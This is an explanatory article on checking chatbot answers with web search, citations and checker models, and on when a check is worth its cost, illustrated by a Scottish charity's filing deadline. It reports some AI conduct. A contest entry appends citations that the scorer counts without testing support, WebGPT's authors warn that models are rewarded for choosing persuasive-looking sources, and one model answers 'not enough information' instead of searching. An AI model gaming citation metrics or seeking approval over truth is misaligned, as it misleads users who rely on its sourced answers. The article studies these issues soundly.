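# Checking language model answers with web search, citations and fact-checking models

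## What it means to check a model's answer

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that a company has trained to answer questions. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot can act on it, reject it, or first spend time or money finding out whether it is right. A check is any procedure that takes time or money and gives a verdict on all or part of an answer. It can be a quick look at a website or an automatic comparison of every sentence of every answer with a store of documents.

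The treasurer of a Scottish charity asks a chatbot when the charity's annual return is due. The model answers ten months after the end of the financial year and cites the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. The treasurer opens the link and finds a real page, *Prepare a charity annual return*, which does give ten months. But Scotland has its own regulator, the Scottish Charity Regulator (OSCR), and OSCR's *Annual reporting* gives nine months. If the charity's year ends on 31 December, the return is due by 30 September, not 31 October, and a treasurer who files in mid-October is late. From the day after the deadline, OSCR shows a red line on the charity's public register entry, and the late date stays there in red for five years.

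Nothing in the model's answer was invented. The period is real, the regulator is real, and the source backs the sentence.

### Why fluency is a poor sign

A model produces its wrong answers by the same process as its right ones, and the prose tends to come out equally smooth. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 questions to 15 models that had no internet access. For the 737 questions that called for a written answer, other models acted as judges and scored each reply on two things: how directly it addressed the question, and how well it agreed with an expert's answer. Across the 15 models the two scores ran in opposite directions (a rank correlation of −0.46). Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest relevance score, 0.82, and a correctness score of only 0.34. Fifteen models is a small sample for a correlation, so the safe reading is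 just that sounding responsive is no evidence of being right. (The correctness score blends factual overlap with similarity of meaning, so 0.34 doesn't mean that 34% of the answers were right. On multiple-choice questions the same models chose correctly between 58% and 90% of the time.)

A model's tone is also the same on a subject it has barely learned as on one it has learned well. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested whether three models could name the right article of a law. For the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, they were right 94 to 100% of the time. For the Saudi equivalent, they were right 6.5 to 40% of the time, and otherwise mostly gave specific, confident and wrong article numbers.

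Asking a model how sure it is may not reveal whether its answer is correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the confidence models assigned to their correct and incorrect answers was mostly hard to tell apart.

Asking twice doesn't reliably help either. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two models for the income limits of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, in every state and the District of Columbia. Neither model could search. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's real figure, and the same one both times, for 25 of 153 items; Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10. That is the treasurer's error again, a genuine number from the wrong place. (Feng ran both models with little or no reasoning before the answer, so an ordinary user may well see fewer such mistakes.)

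Checking an answer with a second model is better than asking the same model again, but the second model is less independent than it seems. When models in the Colombian test got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions. Part of that shortfall is unsurprising, since the vote included two models that scored under 60%. The shared wrong answers are more concerning because they make agreement between models weak evidence that an answer is correct.

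An outside check adds information that doesn't come from the model. The answer "ten months after the end of the financial year" reads the same whether the charity is in Leeds or Dundee, but the two regulators' pages differ because the rules do. A check is useful to the extent that its verdict differs between right and wrong answers.

### Claims, support and the two kinds of error

An answer usually contains several statements, some of which may be right while others are wrong. A *claim* is a single statement that can be true or false on its own. A text *supports* a claim if the text, assuming it is accurate, gives sufficient reason to believe the claim. A page with false information can therefore support a false claim. An answer is *correct* if it is true and answers the question the person asked, regardless of what any source contains.

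A check makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts a wrong answer and a *false rejection* when it rejects a right one. Both rates matter, because a check that rejected every answer would make no false acceptances but would be useless. Reading an answer and deciding whether it seems right is also a check, and it takes very little effort. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged a model's answers of varying length this way. They rejected an estimated 19 to 29% of the right answers and accepted an estimated 46 to 75% of the wrong ones. Which error is worse depends on the consequences. A false acceptance would make the treasurer file late, while a false rejection would waste a few minutes.

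Models that act as judges also respond to fluency. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) inserted four true statements into the reasoning behind each answer, which interrupted its flow without adding errors. Almost all the judge models then passed fewer answers.

### Three ways to check

The most familiar way to check an answer is to look it up on the web. The treasurer can search for a question or claim, read the pages that come back, and decide whether they support the answer. A model with a search tool can also run the query and read the results before it answers. *Retrieval* means fetching texts, from the web or a document store, for a model to read.

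Another way is to have the model cite its sources, putting links, titles or quotations beside its claims. The developer builds this in and the model does it while answering, but the check isn't complete until a person or a program compares each citation with its claim. Without that comparison, a citation may do little more than make the answer look supported. Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, describe their entry in a contest for systems that write fact-checking articles. After the model has finished writing, a simple program appends a citation for any source file that the text mentions without properly citing, and adds a sentence listing the sources that held nothing usable. The contest's scoring program counts all of these citations. Truong and Tian say that this step doesn't test whether a source supports the sentence next to it. Their entry scored 0.90 for coverage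 of the evidence, against 0.33 for the organisers' baseline, and came third of nine.

The last of the three is a *checker model*, a separate model that takes a claim and a text and returns a verdict or a score for how well the text supports the claim. The company behind a chatbot can run one on every sentence before the user sees it, and a user can run one afterwards. The text usually comes from pages that retrieval has fetched or that the first model has cited. Given the treasurer's claim and the Charity Commission's page, a good checker model returns "supported", which is correct about the text but doesn't help the treasurer.

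This work is fairly recent. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) released 185,445 short claims that people had written from Wikipedia sentences, many of them deliberately altered. Annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The researchers avoided "true" and "false" because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting, and their three labels have since become standard. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) combined a search component, which picked passages from 21 million hundred-word pieces of Wikipedia, with a model that used them to write an answer. Replacing the pieces with a newer set updated the system's knowledge. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, trained a model to search Bing, follow links, copy out passages and answer from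 them. The passages were mainly for the human raters, who find it much easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. The researchers also warned that this rewards a model for picking whatever sources raters find convincing. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's GopherCite, which attached a quotation to each answer. The system forced the quotation to match the page word for word, and it could decline to give an answer that scored low.

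### Four questions about a sourced answer

"Does the answer have a good source?" runs together several questions that can come out differently. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, pull them apart for legal answers, and most of their division carries over to other subjects. (They add one that matters mainly in law: whether the source has the authority that the answer gives it, since a dissenting judge's opinion, say, is not binding.)

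**Does the source exist?** A program can often check this by opening the link and searching the page for the quoted words. The source in the treasurer example does exist, but models that cite from memory often fail this check. In the Colombian test, only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong rule or didn't exist. In the 2023 US case *Mata v. Avianca*, the court sanctioned lawyers who had filed precedents that ChatGPT made up.

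**Does it support the claim?** "Sufficient ground" is a demanding standard. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators that "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. The wording of the claim also matters. The Charity Commission's page supports "The annual return is due within ten months", but it supports "*Your* annual return is due within ten months" only if the charity is registered in England or Wales. It is cleaner to judge support for the sentence as the model wrote it, and to ask separately whether that sentence fits the person who asked, though the treasurer's problem could also be classed as one of support.

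**Is it right and current?** Sources can be wrong, and they can disagree. Thorne and colleagues found two Wikipedia pages that ranked Pakistan's economy 41st and 42nd in the world, so Wikipedia both supported and refuted the same claim. A good source may also not be meant literally. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues had raters judge a set of GopherCite's answers to trick questions like this one. When shown the quotations, raters found 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were judged true and informative. A true claim may also have no passage to quote. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which hardly anyone has had reason to write down.

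A more common problem is that a source is out of date. During the pandemic, OSCR allowed charities nine extra months. FVA, an organisation that works with voluntary groups, says the extension covered deadlines from 1 March 2020 to 31 March 2021. A notice from that time supports the answer "eighteen months", which was correct when the notice was published. The usual limit of nine months still applies. OSCR (2025) repeats it in a guide it last updated in April 2026, and the Scottish Government (2023), in its notes on charity legislation, traces it to regulations of 2006.

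**Does it apply to this asker?** The treasurer's answer fails this check. The Charity Commission's page is labelled "Applies to England and Wales", and another government page, *Send a charity's annual return*, notes that Scotland and Northern Ireland have different rules, though it doesn't say what they are. The answer of ten months would still fail if the charity were registered with both the Charity Commission and OSCR, as about 1,300 charities are, because OSCR requires their returns within nine months.

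The treasurer never mentioned Scotland, so the model had to ask or assume. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services that named no country. When told to give one answer, the models used US rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts. Without that instruction, replies to English prompts were often general or compared several countries. The answer can also depend on facts other than location. Taranukhin and Shwartz imagine someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A real and relevant rule gives 30 days, but the paragraph after it gives 60 when a federal agency is a party.

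Some invented variations on the answer to the Scottish treasurer show how freely the four questions come apart:

| Answer and citation | Source exists? | Supports the claim? | Right and current? | Applies to this charity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten months, citing the regulator for England and Wales | yes | yes | yes, in England and Wales | no |
| Eighteen months, citing a Scottish notice from the pandemic | yes | yes | no | it did in 2020 |
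| Nine months, citing the regulator for England and Wales | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Nine months, citing a page that never existed | no | no | yes | yes |

A check that looks only at the citation accepts both wrong answers in this table and rejects both right ones. Such a check presumably does better on real answers than on these four hand-picked rows, but only measurement can show how much better.

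## When a check is worth its cost

Even a check with known error rates isn't always worth running. Looking up the filing deadline takes the treasurer a few minutes and may prevent a late return. Spending the same few minutes checking who played the butler in an old film wouldn't be worthwhile. The two cases differ in how likely the model is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard way of combining these factors.

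### Answering or abstaining

Suppose first that no check is available. Someone with an answer can act on it or *abstain*, which means doing without it. A model deciding whether to reply has the same choice. Acting on a right answer causes no loss, acting on a wrong one causes a loss of L, and abstaining causes a known loss of A whether the answer is right or wrong. If the answer has probability p of being wrong, the average loss from acting is pL, so acting is better than abstaining when p is less than A/L. For example, if A is 20 and L is 100, acting is better when the chance of error is below 20%.

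Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a pattern recognition system should decline to assign an input to a category. The system should reject the input, giving no answer, whenever the probability of the most likely category falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Raising it reduces errors but increases rejections.

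An examiner can build the same threshold into a scoring rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1−t) points. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is q − (1−q)t/(1−t), which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. At t = 0.8 a mistake loses 4 points, the same 4-to-1 ratio as in the example above, where acting on a right answer saves 20 compared with abstaining and acting on a wrong one loses 80. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a rescaled version with threshold τ, which gives 1−τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the expected score for answering is q − τ. A test that gives 0 for both a mistake and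 "I don't know" in effect sets the threshold at zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing.

### Adding a check

Now add the option of checking first, at a cost c. Two numbers describe how well the check works. Its *pass rate for right answers*, R, is the share of right answers that it lets through, and its *pass rate for wrong answers*, W, is the share of wrong answers that it lets through. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an answer is wrong after each verdict:

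after a pass: pW / (pW + (1−p)R)

after a fail: p(1−W) / (p(1−W) + (1−p)(1−R))

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and a check passes 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The check passes 810 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so 30 of the 840 answers that pass (about 3.6%) are wrong. It fails 90 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so 70 of the 160 answers that fail (about 44%) are wrong.

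Suppose the loss is still 100 for acting on a wrong answer and 20 for abstaining. Without a check, it is best to act on every answer, with an average loss of 10. With the check, acting on an answer that passed has an average loss of 3.6, so it is better to act than abstain. Acting on an answer that failed has an average loss of about 44, so it is better to abstain and lose 20. Over the 1,000 answers, the 30 errors that pass the check add up to a loss of 3,000 and the 160 abstentions to a loss of 3,200, which brings the average loss down to 6.2.

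The *value* of a check is how much it reduces expected loss, before subtracting the check's own cost. Here the value is 3.8, so the check is worth running if it costs less than that. More than half of the abstentions discard a right answer, but the check still reduces expected loss because each error it catches saves 80 (the 100 avoided, less the 20 for abstaining), while each right answer it discards adds only 20.

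Dividing R by W gives the *likelihood ratio* of a pass, which is 3 in this example. A pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 3, from 9 to 1 up to 27 to 1. This ratio measures the evidence from a pass but not from a fail. A much stricter check that passes 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has the same ratio, so a pass from it is equally good evidence. But it fails so many right answers that a failed answer still has an 87.5% chance of being right. With these costs, one would act on the answer whether it passed or failed, so the check is worth nothing here.

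### Information that can't change the decision

The strict check is worthless because both of its verdicts lead to the same action. Ronald Howard gave a general theory of such cases in *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). He objected to the use of Shannon's information theory outside communications because it measures information by probabilities alone. Under Shannon's theory, if losing everything on the stock market is as likely as having whale steak for supper, news of either carries the same amount of information.

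Howard instead defined the value of information as the best expected profit with it minus the best expected profit without it. In his example, a company bids for a contract. Its own costs could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs before bidding would add 1/96, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96, although the rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the costs. The rival bid is worth more to know because the company can then choose whether to win the contract and can bid just under that figure. Knowing only its own costs would let it avoid a contract that would lose money, but it would still have to guess what will win.

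Howard also imagined a clairvoyant who removes an uncertainty completely, because the most one would pay the clairvoyant is an upper limit on the value of any real test. In the worked example, a perfect check would reduce the average loss to 2, all of it from abstaining on the 10% of answers that are wrong. A check that only passes or fails answers could be worth at most 8, and the imperfect check is worth a little under half of that.

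Information has value only if it can change the decision. This principle follows from Howard's definition, though the wording comes from later authors. SIPTA's *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of slides from a summer school on probability, gives a short proof that assumes the evidence is free. Whatever action looked best before the evidence came in is still available afterwards, so choosing afterwards can't do worse on average. It does better if the evidence sometimes leads to a different final choice, and equally well if it never does. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives the same rule for medical tests, which are useful only if their results are likely to influence treatment.

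Scoring a check by how much it reduces the risk of a fixed action, such as acting on the answer, breaks this principle. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score can never be positive. In the worked example, a pass lowers the expected loss of acting from 10 to 3.57, but a fail raises it to 43.75. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is 0.84 × 3.57 + 0.16 × 43.75, which is still 10. The check doesn't change whether the answer is right, so someone who will act regardless gains nothing from it. Subtracting the cost of the check makes the score negative, so a system that used it to decide when to check would never check. The check's whole value of 3.8 comes from being able to abstain after a fail.

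### Stakes that are too low or too high

In the table below, the worked example varies only the cost of a wrong answer. All figures are average losses per answer, and the last two columns exclude the cost of the check.

| Cost of acting on a wrong answer | Always act | Always abstain | Check, then take the better option | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
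| 200 | 20 | 20 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| 400 | 40 | 20 | 15.2 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The check can change the decision only when a wrong answer costs between about 46 and 560. The lower limit is the cost of abstaining divided by the chance of error after a fail, or 20/0.4375. The upper limit is the same 20 divided by the chance of error after a pass. When a wrong answer costs 10, acting on a failed answer carries an expected loss of only 4.4, less than the 20 for abstaining, so one would act whatever the verdict. When a wrong answer costs 1,000, even an answer that passed carries an expected loss of 36, so one would always abstain. The check is most valuable when a wrong answer costs 200, because acting and abstaining would otherwise be equally good. If the check itself costs 2, it is worth running only when a wrong answer costs between about 74 and 493.

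Wang and colleagues prove a general version for agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools) that rely on facts remembered from earlier sessions. For example, an agent might have a customer's address on file from sixty days ago. It can reasonably send routine printed documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable, even though the stored address is the same in both cases.

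Their proposition assumes a fixed probability p that the remembered fact is false, a positive cost of abstaining, and a single check that is equally reliable on true and false facts and better than a coin toss. Only the loss from acting on a false fact varies, and the best choice depends on where that loss falls relative to two thresholds. Below the lower threshold it is best to act without checking, between the two it is best to check, and at or above the upper one it is best to abstain without checking. Both thresholds lie within the limits just described, which are A divided by the chance of error after a fail and A divided by the chance of error after a pass. If the check is expensive enough, the thresholds meet and the middle region disappears. When the loss is large enough that one would abstain if there were no check, checking is best exactly when its cost is less than the chance of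 a pass times what a pass saves. With a loss of 400 in the worked example, this product is 0.84 × (20 − 400 × 0.0357), or 4.8, the figure in the table.

The worked example breaks one of these conditions, equal reliability, since its check passes 90% of right answers but fails only 70% of wrong ones. The proof's conclusion still holds, because the proof uses equal reliability only to show that a pass makes an error less likely and a fail makes it more likely. That is true of any check that passes right answers more often than wrong ones.

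Above the upper threshold, the stakes are too high for a single fixed, fallible check to be worth doing. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are dangerous together might check the answer with a quick web search, or might ignore the chatbot and call a pharmacist, which corresponds to abstaining. If a mistake could be so serious that they should call the pharmacist whatever the search finds, the search is a waste of time.

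Unlike other checks, a perfect check can be worthwhile however high the stakes, because an answer that passes it is certain to be right. Wang and colleagues show that this holds as long as the check costs less than (1−p)A, the chance that the answer is right times the cost of abstaining, which is 18 in the worked example. If a perfect check costs more than this, it is not strictly the best option at any stakes. For an imperfect check, the highest stakes at which it is useful depend largely on the share of wrong answers it passes. If the example's check passed 10% of wrong answers instead of 30%, its upper limit would rise from 560 to 1,640, while its lower limit would only fall from 46 to 40.

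### When the chance of error varies

The same three regions appear if the stakes stay fixed and the chance of error varies. From 1975 on, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out this version of the problem for doctors deciding when to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. Below a "test threshold", the disease is so unlikely that the doctor would withhold treatment even after a positive result. Above a "test-treatment threshold", it is so likely that the doctor would treat even after a negative one. The test is worth doing only between the two thresholds, and may not be worth doing even there if it is costly or harmful, according to the review *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023).

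Both thresholds change with the consequences, sometimes by a lot. One study in the review asked doctors what they would do for hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient, their choices implied testing when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the range was 0.08% to 23%, so at 23% or above the doctor should start treatment without waiting for the same test.

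In the worked example, where a wrong answer means a loss of 100, the check is useful only if between about 3.4% and 43% of the model's answers are wrong. A reader who estimates the error rate at 3% will act on an answer even if it fails the check, and one who estimates it at 50% will abstain even if the answer passes, so the check changes neither decision.

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) applies the model to research papers. Readers can ignore a paper, verify it, or trust it unread, and the author's reputation represents p, the probability that the paper is right. Compared with ignoring the paper, relying on a correct result gains the reader V and relying on an incorrect one loses D. If verification is perfect, it is better than ignoring the paper when pV exceeds the cost of verifying, and better than trusting it when (1 − p)D exceeds that cost. Readers therefore verify papers by authors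 with middling reputations, but verify none if the cost reaches VD/(V+D).

In the worked example, V is 20 and D is 80, so a perfect check that costs 4 is worthwhile when the chance that the answer is right is between 20% and 95%. A check that costs 16 or more is never worthwhile. If a model improves from 90% right to 96% right while the stakes and the cost of the check stay the same, a sensible user therefore stops checking. The user is still better off overall, but the 4% of answers that are wrong now go unnoticed.

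### A test with software agents

Wang and colleagues tested the idea in ToolSandbox, a simulator in which agents use tools to send messages, look up contacts and change settings. They built 3,520 cases and kept 640 for the final test. In each case, the agent gathered facts in a first session. The researchers then either changed the simulated world without telling the agent or left it as it was, and the agent worked from memory until it proposed an action with real consequences. Some changes made a crucial fact false. Others changed something irrelevant, or made a check noisy, contradictory or unavailable.

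A program called AMV-Guard reviewed the proposed action before it was executed. It listed the remembered facts that the action depended on, estimated how likely each was to be wrong, and ran the check with the greatest value after costs. It recalculated the values after each result. When no further check was worthwhile, it either allowed the action or declined it. If a crucial fact had turned out false, it sent the agent back to plan again. The main comparison was with a static policy that had the same estimates, costs and reliabilities but chose all its checks before seeing any results.

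| Policy | Mean cost of checks | Cases with a harmful action let through | Cases with an approved action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 0 | 66.67% | 100% |
| Check everything | 1.976 | 23.67% | 62.67% |
| Static policy | 1.843 | 0% | 38.83% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.219 | 0% | 44.17% |

AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks than the static policy and approved actions in more of the cases. Neither approved a harmful action. Two thirds of the actions the agent first proposed were harmful, which helps explain why AMV-Guard approved something in only 44% of cases. Both policies approved all of the safe ones. The policy of checking everything did worse on harm than either, because it usually went ahead after its checks without weighing the remaining risk.

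The zeros cover only the program's own decisions. The figure is 7.03% with AMV-Guard and 6.82% with the static policy if it includes harm from the agent's planning mistakes, which a check on its memory could not catch. AMV-Guard also saved 42.3% and 58.9% with two other language models, though with one of them it approved actions in fewer cases than the static policy did. In AppWorld, another simulator, the researchers could use only the core of the method. There it spent 21.3% less but completed slightly fewer tasks (28.0% against 30.5%). That comparison used 100 tasks, too few to settle which policy is better.

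In a separate experiment that bears more directly on the proposition, the researchers took 500 cases, kept the action and the evidence the same, and changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the cases at the low level, 15.8% at the medium level and 62.8% at the high level. At the high level it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through in 64.2% of cases. At the medium level, however, both versions let them through in 64.2% of cases. The experiment shows the move from acting to checking quite clearly. It doesn't show checking decline at still higher stakes, since the share of cases with a check was still rising at the highest level tested.

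Sometimes two checks together can change a decision that neither could change alone, just as knowing both its costs and the rival bid was worth slightly more to Howard's bidder (29/96) than the sum of the separate values. In such cases, a program that looks only one check ahead assigns no value to the first check and never starts. On development data, AMV-Guard approved 17.0% of safe actions when it looked one check ahead and all of them when it could look two ahead. It approved no harmful actions in either setting. Longer sequences of checks, and policies for whole streams of answers, need more than the three-option model.

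### What the model leaves out

A check that can replace a wrong answer is much more useful than one that can only reject it. In the model a check returns only a pass or a fail, but looking something up often gives more. If the treasurer searches for the Scottish rule, the page that shows the language model's answer to be wrong also gives the right one. Suppose that every fail in the worked example gave the user the right answer at no extra cost. The value of the check at a loss of 100 would rise from 3.8 to 7. It would also be positive outside the old limits, at 0.7 for a loss of 10 and 3.2 for a loss of 1,000. Howard's principle still holds, because the user can now act differently after a fail.

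At other times, a failed check means more work. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand, and that effort counts as part of the effort of using AI. The three-option model can cover this case if A stands for the effort of doing the work oneself and the result is reliable. The same check is therefore worth a different amount to an expert, who can redo the task easily, than to a beginner, who can't.

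How much a reader gives up to make a check also varies, because the same attention could be used elsewhere. Kuhle's readers have limited attention for a growing pile of papers. As AI makes writing easier, each check displaces another that might have been more useful, so readers give up more by checking and verify a shrinking share of the papers. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading material that may be AI-generated, similarly assumes that effort is limited. Its users accept, verify or discard each item depending on their trust, the stakes and how much effort they have left. The stakes range from 0.95 for medicine to 0.20 for casual explanations, and if they were all zero, the users would accept everything.

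The probability of error is harder to estimate. The worked example assumed that 10% of answers are wrong. A user who believed the figure was 3% would see no point in checking and would keep losing 10 per answer instead of 6.2 plus the cost of checking. Language models also tend to underestimate their own error rates. When Wang and colleagues gave AMV-Guard raw confidence figures instead of corrected ones, it ran no checks and let a harmful action through in 65.83% of cases. The correction made the figures better *calibrated*. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the cases that get 0.8 turn out right. Fitting the correction to all the training data reduced harmful approvals to zero. With a tenth of the data, the rate was 3.40%, and AMV-Guard also rejected 14% of the safe actions.

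Agents that decide when to look further have the same weakness. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found that language models failed to make the best choices even in simple settings where exploring carried a penalty, and that they balanced results against that penalty better when given calibrated estimates of what they knew. Models also rely partly on the wrong signals when deciding whether to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models' stated confidence helped predict whether they would abstain, even after accounting for the probabilities they had assigned to the possible answers. Yet stated confidence predicted whether they were right less well than those probabilities did.

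Calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Terven and colleagues trained a version of the model Qwen3-14B to judge whether the original model's answers were right, and released only the answers whose estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold. On trivia questions, this judge raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut errors among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with using the original model's own calibrated confidence. When the researchers applied the judge to a different collection of factual questions without recalibrating it, it still beat the model's own confidence but scored worse than a system that replied "I don't know" to everything. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule also stops giving the best trade-off between errors and rejections when its input probabilities contain mistakes, and proposes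 a separate threshold for each category of data.

Confirming that a model's stated probabilities are right gets harder as the model improves. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that, with m labelled answers and an error rate ε, no method can in general measure miscalibration more finely than about (Lε/m)^(1/3), where L limits how sharply accuracy can change as stated confidence changes. Measuring miscalibration to within a fixed fraction of the error rate therefore takes a number of labelled answers that grows with 1/ε². A model that is wrong 1% of the time needs about 100 times as many as one that is wrong 10% of the time, or about 10 times as many if the tester chooses which questions to test. Another model's judgements can't replace the labels, because any method without labels can be wildly wrong about calibration in the worst case.

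Someone also has to decide how large the losses are. In the tuberculosis review, the probability thresholds calculated from the harms of treating and not treating were around 2 to 3%, while most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20 to 50%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may mind harm they cause more than harm they fail to prevent. The calculation leaves out this difference, so the doctors aren't necessarily wrong. Whether people weigh checks on AI answers in the same way would have to be tested separately.

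The two pass rates are also averages, which can hide large differences between kinds of answers. In *Audit-of-Understanding*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025) have a model list the assumptions behind its solution to a mathematical problem and then audit each one. They describe the audit with two error rates, which they assume by default to be uniform and average over all problems. Such averages could mislead when the check is on a chatbot's answers. A check that passes 30% of wrong answers overall might catch nearly every invented source but almost no answers taken from the wrong country's rules. If it passes the treasurer's kind of wrong answer as often as it passes right ones, a pass doesn't change the treasurer's chance of error, and the check is worth nothing to the treasurer at any stakes.

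## Looking an answer up on the web

The treasurer could check the ten-month deadline with a web search, but the search would probably need to include the word "Scotland" to work. It should then lead to OSCR's page, which gives a limit of nine months. If the treasurer leaves the word out, the search may lead back to the Charity Commission's page and seem to confirm the mistake.

A lookup has five steps, whether a person or a program does it: decide whether to search, turn the claim into queries, choose and read pages, judge the claim, and stop or search again. The template for automating them is SAFE, a program that Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE used a language model to split a long answer into single facts and rewrite each one so that it made sense alone. For each relevant fact, the model wrote up to five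 Google queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then labelled the fact "supported" or "not supported".

Wei and colleagues compared these labels with those that paid crowd workers had given to about 16,000 facts in earlier research. The two agreed 72% of the time. The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76 and with the crowd workers in 19. The comparison was a little unfair to the crowd workers, and some of the 76 may be due to their having judged the facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search everything Google indexes. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, against $4 for the crowd workers.

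SAFE followed a fixed routine and read only the short extracts on Google's results page. Chatbots with their own search tools and newer, separate checking programs have largely replaced it. The chatbots choose when to search, so they may look something up before the user sees any answer. Newer checking programs such as ClaimCheck read and summarise whole articles.

### Deciding whether to search

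SAFE searched for every relevant fact, but a chatbot has to decide when to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested how five commercial models make that decision, using 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were on general knowledge. Each of the others was about one fact from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, which were published too late, as far as the researchers knew, to be in the models' training data. One question was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question had "not enough information" as an option.

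GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast chose well when to search, doing so on 90 to 92% of the news questions and only 2 of the 200 general ones. Both got 83% of the news questions right with search, compared with 37% and 24% without it. Mistral Small searched on just 39 of 191 news questions, although it got 38 of those 39 right. On 90 of the others, it chose "not enough information" instead of searching. Having the search tool raised its accuracy on the news questions only from 39% to 42%.

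Models that seem good at judging when to search are partly reacting to how the question is worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a hint such as "recent" or a year, while only one of the general questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model from −1 to 1 on the news questions, adding a point when it searched and answered correctly and usually subtracting one when it didn't search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast averaged 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a hint and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without, though the questions without a hint may also have been harder to search for. "When is our annual return due?" contains no such hint and sounds like textbook knowledge, so a model that goes by wording could easily answer it from memory.

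The comparison between products is less reliable. The researchers ran each question only once per setting, and their instruction to search only for current or obscure facts never reached GPT-5 mini. They also could not reliably tell when Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude 3.5 Haiku had searched. All five models are well behind current models.

A model may search when it should and still end up with a worse answer. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate three questions about any use of a tool:

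- Does the model need it, meaning that its answer without the tool would fall below an acceptable standard?
- Is the tool useful, meaning that the answer scores higher with it than without it?
- Is the gain worth the cost? With a budget of K searches, the best policy spends them on the K questions with the largest gains.

Usefulness is limited by the starting score, since an answer that already scores 0.9 out of 1 can gain at most 0.1. The framework is similar to calculating the value of a check, but it leaves out the stakes. A wrong filing deadline and a wrong film credit lower the score by the same amount, so anyone using it for real decisions has to account for the harm each error would cause.

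In one experiment, seven models described 500 people, places and other things that had come up in real chatbot conversations. Another model scored the descriptions. The table shows five of the seven. The number in brackets is the share of questions on which each of them searched.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
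| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
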